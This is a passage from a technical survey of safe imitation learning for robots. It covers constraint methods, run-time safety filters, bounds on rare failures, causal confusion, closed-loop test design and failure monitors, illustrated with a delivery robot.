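A formula replaces the multiplier update for setting α. If the cost of the policy's first action is 1 higher than that of the recorded action, α is 2.7 times its base value; if it is 1 lower, α is 0.37 times its base value. Because the limit b no longer appears, training discourages cost without enforcing a particular limit.

They tested the method on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards to avoid. Each had 50 undesirable runs and no recorded rewards or costs. On average, the learned policies beat the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 and still performed the tasks well. Training used only recorded data, so the robot never had to try anything dangerous.

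The results depend on what the undesirable runs contain. In one navigation task, safety gradually declined as the number of undesirable runs fell from 50 to 5. It also declined as the share of mislabelled runs rose to 50%, although the method still beat its competitors with 20% mislabelled. When the undesirable set also included runs that were merely unsuccessful, none of the methods learned a safe policy, because too few of the examples showed danger. For the delivery robot, fifty recordings of clipped kerbs would contain no information about the dangers of a level crossing.

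### Matching how often the expert visits each state

An expert may follow rules that nobody recorded. One way to inherit them is to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(state at step t is s)

The expected total cost of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a)C(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure and C is the cost function. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, their expected total costs are equal for every cost function, including those for rules the designer doesn't know about. The learner also breaks those rules exactly as often as the expert does. If the occupancy measures are only nearly equal, a small difference in visits to a very costly state can still change the expected total cost a lot.

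Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise a task reward subject to a limit on the distance from the expert. In practice, they constrain the log loss on the demonstrations minus a term that rewards variety, rather than measuring visits directly. The constraint's multiplier rises whenever this quantity exceeds the limit. Besides demonstrations, the learner needs the task reward and a chance to practise.

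The new method was tested on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The marble was not supposed to cross a certain line or enter a certain circle, but the program was given only 40 games played by a person who mostly followed these rules. The learned policy broke them an average of 0.087 times per game, compared with 1.54 for a method that first infers a cost from the demonstrations and 1.99 for training on reward alone. With seven circles and two lines, the new method averaged 1.71 violations. The test games began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs from unfamiliar ones.

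### Pushing the expert towards danger

Adding random noise to the expert's actions produces demonstrations of recovery, but most random pushes don't put the robot in danger. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, choose the most harmful push instead. At each step, a program simulates hundreds of control sequences and finds the ones that keep the robot furthest from any obstacle. It then pushes the robot the opposite way, with a random strength up to a set maximum, while the expert tries to recover. As with random noise, the policy trains on the action the expert intended.

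In simulation, a small quadrotor trained this way avoided collisions in 73% of flights, compared with 41% for one trained by plain cloning. In a real room with the same layout, it completed 9 of 12 flights, while the cloned quadrotor completed 3. The cloned quadrotor often backed away from an obstacle and then kept flying backwards past a clear opening, because its demonstrations contained hardly any backward flight.

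Random noise brought no improvement with a simulated four-legged robot, but collisions fell from 37% to 19% of runs as the maximum strength of the deliberate pushes rose from 30% to 70% of the robot's control range. Pushes that are too strong put the robot where it cannot recover, and the policy learns little from those demonstrations. The expert must also know how to recover. In a car-racing test, DAgger did worse than plain cloning because the scripted expert gave erratic advice when the car was off the expert's usual line.

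### Filters at run time

The remedies so far change the policy, which then acts without further checks. A run-time filter checks every action before the robot carries it out. Each time, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps the robot in the safe set, whereas a failure monitor only raises an alarm. If the robot starts in the safe set and the filter's model is accurate, the filter protects it in every state it reaches, including states absent from the training data.

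For Cao and Borrelli's expert, this protection increased lap time by about 1%. Filters sometimes impair performance more or protect less. A filter needs accurate estimates of the robot's position and speed, which are difficult to guarantee from camera images, and one that intervenes constantly can pull the robot far from its intended route. Qiu and colleagues tested a simpler filter on a racing car. The filter took over only when it predicted a collision within the next 50 steps. It reduced collisions, but the policy trained with deliberate pushes crashed less often without the filter than the plain clone did with it. The clone was sometimes already heading for the kerb at high speed when the filter reacted.

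| Method | Information needed | What the theory promises | Effect of wrong information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | A measure of violation and a weight | A small remaining violation in training states, for convex problems | Hazards labelled safe add no penalty |
| Lagrange multiplier | A measure of violation and a limit | The limit holds on the training data, if training converges | The policy meets the wrong limit |
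| Alternating steps | A filter that finds the nearest safe action | Actions approach the safe set in training states, under strict conditions | Training moves actions towards unsafe targets |
| Margin against forbidden actions | A machine that refuses them | Nothing about safety | A hazard never refused counts as valid |
| Cost from undesirable runs | Marked examples of bad runs | Nothing about the true cost | A hazard missing from the examples looks acceptable |
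| Matching visits | Demonstrations, a reward and practice | The expert's cost under every rule, if the match is exact | The learner repeats the expert's violations |
| Deliberate pushes | A simulator and an expert who can recover | Nothing about safety | The policy copies bad recoveries |
| Run-time filter | The current state and an accurate model | Safety in every state reached, from a safe start | The filter lets unsafe actions through |

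Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback after safety training, because their guarantee covers only the training states. If the same filter is used in training and at run time, its errors will affect both. For example, if it wrongly treats wet paving as dry, the delivery robot will learn to take corners too fast in the rain, and the filter will then let it do so. The run-time filter should therefore use a separately tested model, or at least a wider safety margin than the one used in training.

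## Judging whether the trained policy is safe

Before the delivery robot operates around people, its designer needs to know how often it is likely to hurt someone. A proof that the policy stays close to the operator's behaviour is of limited help, because disasters are rare and a policy can be close overall yet cause them far more often than the operator does.

### Rare disasters under an imitation bound

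Total variation distance is a common measure of closeness. If P and Q are the distributions of the expert's and the policy's runs, it is

½ × the sum, over all possible runs, of |P(run) − Q(run)|

The total variation distance between the policy's runs and the operator's is the largest difference in how likely any one event, such as hitting a pedestrian, is under each. Suppose this distance is at most 0.01 and the operator causes a certain disaster once in a million runs. The policy could then cause it in about 1% of its runs, or 10,000 times as often. For example, a policy would satisfy the bound if it copied the operator perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and drove into traffic in the other one.

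The guarantee for log loss uses the Hellinger distance D, which is tighter for rare events. If the expert causes a disaster with probability ε, the policy causes it with probability at most

(√ε + D)²

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, D² is at most 0.0034, so a disaster that occurs in one in a million of the expert's runs could still occur in up to 0.35% of the trained policy's runs. Lowering that 0.35% limit to four in a million would take about 34 million demonstrations.

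Even a perfect imitator repeats the expert's unsafe acts. An operator who makes 20 trips a day and has a serious accident once in 100,000 trips has one about every 14 years. A fleet of 500 robots that copy this operator exactly, each making 20 trips a day, has one every ten days.

### An imitator that asks for help

The pessimistic imitator described earlier has a bound that applies to each event separately. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses weights to decide which models of the expert are plausible. Each candidate model starts with a prior weight, which changes whenever the expert acts. A model counts as plausible while its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The probability that the imitator asks for help at a given step is θ.

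While the true model is on the list, the imitator's own choices give no action a higher probability than the expert does, and asking the expert adds at most θ times the expert's probability. The total for any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the expert's. These factors multiply over a run. If θ is 0.1 at ten steps and zero at all others, the combined factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a disaster that the expert would cause with a probability of one in a million stays below three in a million. A disaster that the expert would never cause has probability zero.

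The general theorem is much weaker, because a disaster might happen mainly in runs where the imitator queries the expert unusually often. With three actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.001 and a prior weight of 0.1 on the true model, its upper bound on the imitator's probability of causing a disaster is below 1 only if the expert's probability is below about e^(−900,000). The theorem proves that the imitator's probability goes to zero as the expert's does, but it is too weak to certify a one-in-a-million risk.

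The bound also applies only to runs in which the true model stays on the list. The probability that it is dropped is at most α divided by its prior weight, which is 1% in this example. Reducing this maximum to one in a million requires making α 10,000 times smaller, and the theorem's limit on the number of requests for help grows with the cube of 1/α.

The list must include the true model, and the designer has to guess that model's prior weight to choose α. The expert must be available at every step. The expert and the surroundings must also react in the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. This assumption fails if the operator pays less attention after the robot has been driving. However, the theory does not require practice runs that restart after a crash or an upper limit on how harmful a disaster can be.

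In a toy example, the imitator did far better than the theorem requires. It learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million candidate models of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which needed a decision. The imitator asked for help 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

### Held-out error and success on a real robot

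Designers more often judge a policy by its loss on demonstrations kept out of training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared this measure with how a low-cost robot arm performed. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket.

Cowling trained four families of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a sequence of actions and minimises absolute error. Diffusion Policy is a widely used diffusion method. SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained flow-matching models that also take a written instruction. Cowling tested 82 checkpoints (saved versions of the trained networks) by measuring the average gap between predicted and demonstrated joint positions in 25 held-out demonstrations, then ran the same checkpoints on the robot for 930 attempts in total.

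Most demonstrations began with a pause, a median of 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. Cowling therefore also trained Diffusion Policy on a copy of the data with the pauses cut out. The table gives rank correlations between held-out error and success. A negative number means lower error went with more success.

| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Checkpoints with the same demonstrations | Attempts in which the arm never started |
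|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses cut | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, pauses kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Within each family, the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations between error and success differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

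Between families, lower error went with less success. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows was +0.90. Diffusion Policy with the pauses kept had the lowest error of all, but it succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 106 of them the arm never started.

Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure to start moving, because the operator always moved eventually. A policy that stays still even scores well on the opening pause, when the operator was still too. For matched Diffusion Policy models, cutting out the pauses raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while held-out error looked slightly worse (though on a different set of frames). Random variation in training also affected how often a policy started. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their errors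 differed by only about 1%.

The error was informative about success in attempts where the arm moved. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success in those attempts was −0.81, but its correlation with how often the arm started moving was only −0.18. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and nearly equal success rates once the arm moved (71% and 73%), although their overall success rates were 38% and 73%. The −0.81 correlation may still be due in large part to the amount of data, because the error followed the number of demonstrations almost exactly and Cowling did not repeat the comparison with the number of demonstrations for attempts where the arm moved.

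The ranking between families is seriously confounded because Cowling measured error over different numbers of steps: 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, so the shorter span lowered Diffusion Policy's measured error relative to the others. Only the error levels of SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly.

The room was also about half as bright in the tests as in the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy with the pauses kept started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2. Each family trained for a fixed number of steps, so a policy with more demonstrations trained on each one less often. The study covers one task on one arm, with about ten attempts for most checkpoints. A companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by two successes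 in ten on average.

Held-out action error remains useful for deciding when to stop training, but the training loss computed on held-out data can be misleading even for this purpose. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while their action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

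### Low loss from the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the expert's actions from something that does not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes only when the light is on fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes for a pedestrian.

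This fault can make extra information harmful. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment that compared policies with and without a record of the car's past positions. The record improved held-out perplexity (a measure based on log loss, where lower is better) from 0.99 to 0.83. But the car drove about half as far, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although the counts varied widely.

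A policy can often infer the expert's previous action from past observations, and predicting that the expert will repeat it can be very accurate. Suppose the delivery robot waits 30 seconds at a crossing and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the log has 600 entries and one change of action. A policy that always repeats the previous action makes only one error on this log, but when it controls the robot, it never leaves the kerb. Testing on new recordings of the same operator doesn't expose the fault, because repeating the previous action predicts those well too.

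In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues looked for this shortcut in six simulated control tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, it predicted the learned policy's actions more accurately than the expert's. The policies whose actions were easiest to predict tended to earn less reward. Some policies imitating a two-legged runner never started moving.

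*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar fault, the inertia problem. A stationary car in the training data is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating and has trouble setting off again. The paper's partial remedy was to train the network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it relied less on the speed reading.

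Not all newer policies rely too heavily on past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that ordinary regression policies did, while diffusion policies used past actions too little. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that long histories often did little harm, given enough data and a suitable network. They note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains failures in Diffusion Policy.

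Large pretrained models can still learn the wrong cue. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a food-packing task in which every training episode began with two burgers on the table and the operator always packed one first. When the researchers varied the scene, the models skipped the burger and went to the fries.

A designer can look for such shortcuts by changing an input that should not matter, such as a dashboard light, and checking whether the action changes. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find inputs that mislead the policy and hide them from it, without further help from the expert. The paper demonstrates this method on only two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

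### Designing the closed-loop test

These faults appear when the policy's own actions determine what it meets next, so the main safety evidence has to come from closed-loop tests. For the delivery robot, the designer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the policy, the intended conditions of use and the definition of each kind of failure before the first trial.
2. Run complete trips from starting points chosen at random from those conditions, with the robot at rest.
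3. Run a separate set from perturbed starts, such as a wheel on the grass, poor light, a bicycle in an odd position or a stop halfway through a turn.
4. Record every trip and sort the failures by the harm they did or could have done.
5. Calculate an upper limit on the rate of each kind of failure.

The random and perturbed trips need separate totals. Perturbed starts are good at finding faults, but their failure rate does not estimate how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

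A success rate alone doesn't show how harmful the failures are. In Cowling's full set of 1,340 attempts, the arm never started in 282 and hit the basket, the table or a camera in 48. Both count equally as failures, though only the collisions could break something. For the delivery robot, the harm also depends on location, since a failure to start that would be a nuisance at the depot is an emergency on a level crossing.

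A benchmark can also hide collisions by counting runs that include them as successes. In an older test in the CARLA driving simulator, a car succeeded if it reached its destination, whatever it had hit on the way, and collisions were reported separately. Codevilla and colleagues replaced this test with NoCrash, which ends a run and counts it as a failure after any collision above a set force. Recordings also help make scoring accurate. Cowling compared the operator's score sheet with the joint and camera data and found 27 contradictions, which lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463.

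If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 4.9%. So after 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n after no failures and about 4.7/n after one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
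|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The trials must be independent and resemble real use. A trip of 3,000 steps is one trial, and thirty trips from each of ten starting points reveal little about an eleventh. Choosing the best of many policies also invalidates the calculation. If 20 policies each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them completes 300 trials without failing. The chosen policy therefore needs a new set of trials, as does any policy retrained after a failure.

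Few projects can run three million trips, but staging a known hazard can reduce the number needed. Suppose a child steps out in front of the robot once in 10,000 trips. If the robot avoids a child-sized dummy in all 300 varied trials, its collision rate in that situation is below about 1%, so its collision rate per trip from this hazard is below about one in a million. This assumes that the staged encounters are as hard as real ones and that the estimate of how often real ones happen is good. The method also doesn't cover hazards the designer didn't think of.

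### Monitoring for failures at run time

A monitor can warn of some failures while the robot is working. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built one for robot arms that also corrects the policy's action. It scores whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the scene resembles the training images and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network combines these three scores into a single score h, and changes their weights during the task because the gripper unavoidably blocks the camera's view in the final moments of a grasp.

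A good score now can still lead to failure later, so a second network estimates the worst score to come. Its training target at step t is

yₜ = min(hₜ, γyₜ₊₁)

where γ is 0.99 and the last value is +1 for a completed task and −1 for a failed one. If the next three scores are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2, the target is already about −0.2 while the scene still looks good. Ahmed and Begum call the estimate a Q-value, although it follows the lowest future score instead of adding up rewards. When it falls below zero, the program moves the action in small steps in the direction that raises the estimate, and stops when the estimate reaches zero or after ten steps.

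Training this network requires many failed runs, which Ahmed and Begum produced in a realistic 3D copy of the workspace built from 100 photographs. They moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise to the policy. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed.

They then tested the monitor on two tasks, picking out a particular sweet and putting an object in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs without the monitor and in every run with it, including 200 simulated and 50 real runs of each task. Even with no failures in 50 real runs, the true failure rate on a task could still be nearly 6%.

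Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A 25% success rate in 50 runs would mean 12.5 successes, and the paper gives the average warning time as both 410 and 23 milliseconds. The difference in warning time matters because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 60 cm in 410 milliseconds and about 3 cm in 23.

Ahmed and Begum also tested a popular alternative that trains five copies of the policy and treats disagreement between them as a warning. It detected unsafe states barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This is a problem for any practical imitator that gets help only when its models disagree. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by assuming that one of the models is correct, but five networks trained on the same demonstrations may all have learned the same wrong cue.

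TAIL-Safe becomes unreliable when objects are further out of place than in its training runs. The 3D copy predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. More importantly, TAIL-Safe uses "safe" to mean that the arm is likely to finish the task. None of its three scores measures the distance to a person's hand, so a delivery robot would need different scores.

The monitor needs its own test. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of failures, testers need about 300 independent failures, and the monitor must catch them all. False alarms matter too. TAIL-Safe wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe states, which at ten decisions a second would mean a false alarm about every six seconds. That does little harm if an alarm only adjusts the next action, but a robot that stopped each time would hardly move. The designer also has to choose a response that is safe wherever the alarm sounds. The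 robot can stop on an empty pavement, but on a level crossing it should first get clear of the tracks.
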